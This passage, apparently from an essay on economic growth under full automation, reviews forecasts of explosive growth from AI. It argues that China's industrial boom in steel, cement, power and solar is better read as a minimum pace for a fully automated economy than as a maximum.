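Economists who model full automation tend to find fast growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising 30% above its previous peak in a single year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in 2.6 years. China's economy grew less than half as fast even in the best year of its 2000–2015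 boom. Shulman reads Erdil and Besiroglu's review as showing that it is hard to find plausible numbers for which full automation would not lead to explosive growth. Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, is more cautious and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### A floor, a ceiling or a poor comparison

China's boom is only a small part of this debate. Shulman cites Chinese cities and Dubai as evidence that construction can go very fast where governments allow it. Binder guesses that China's maximum growth rate would be somewhat higher than America's. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial race. China's record offers some support for the idea, since local officials gave out land and permits quickly, but they also approved many coal plants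 the country didn't need.

China's buildout is a poor guide to the maximum speed of industrial growth, because people in China and elsewhere have already beaten several of its figures. Japan's steelmakers did so over 23 years, as did China's own builders of modern cement kilns. Consumption, home building and a lack of customers were the main things that slowed China, and none of them limits how fast people or machines can build.

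China's buildout is better treated as a minimum speed for a single country that has fully automated its industry and wants to expand. Robots that could do everything a Chinese building crew did could at least match the crew's pace, and they would leave more output to reinvest. This minimum would apply to steel, cement and power after the first few years, when factories for machinery and parts had caught up, but not to solar cells, whose eight-month doublings began with a single small factory.

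The world as a whole could take longer than China did to complete its first doubling, because China relied on other countries. It imported ore, solar equipment and power station designs, and exported its surplus steel and most of its early solar panels. If every country tried to expand at China's speed at the same time, they would all compete for the same mines and machines.
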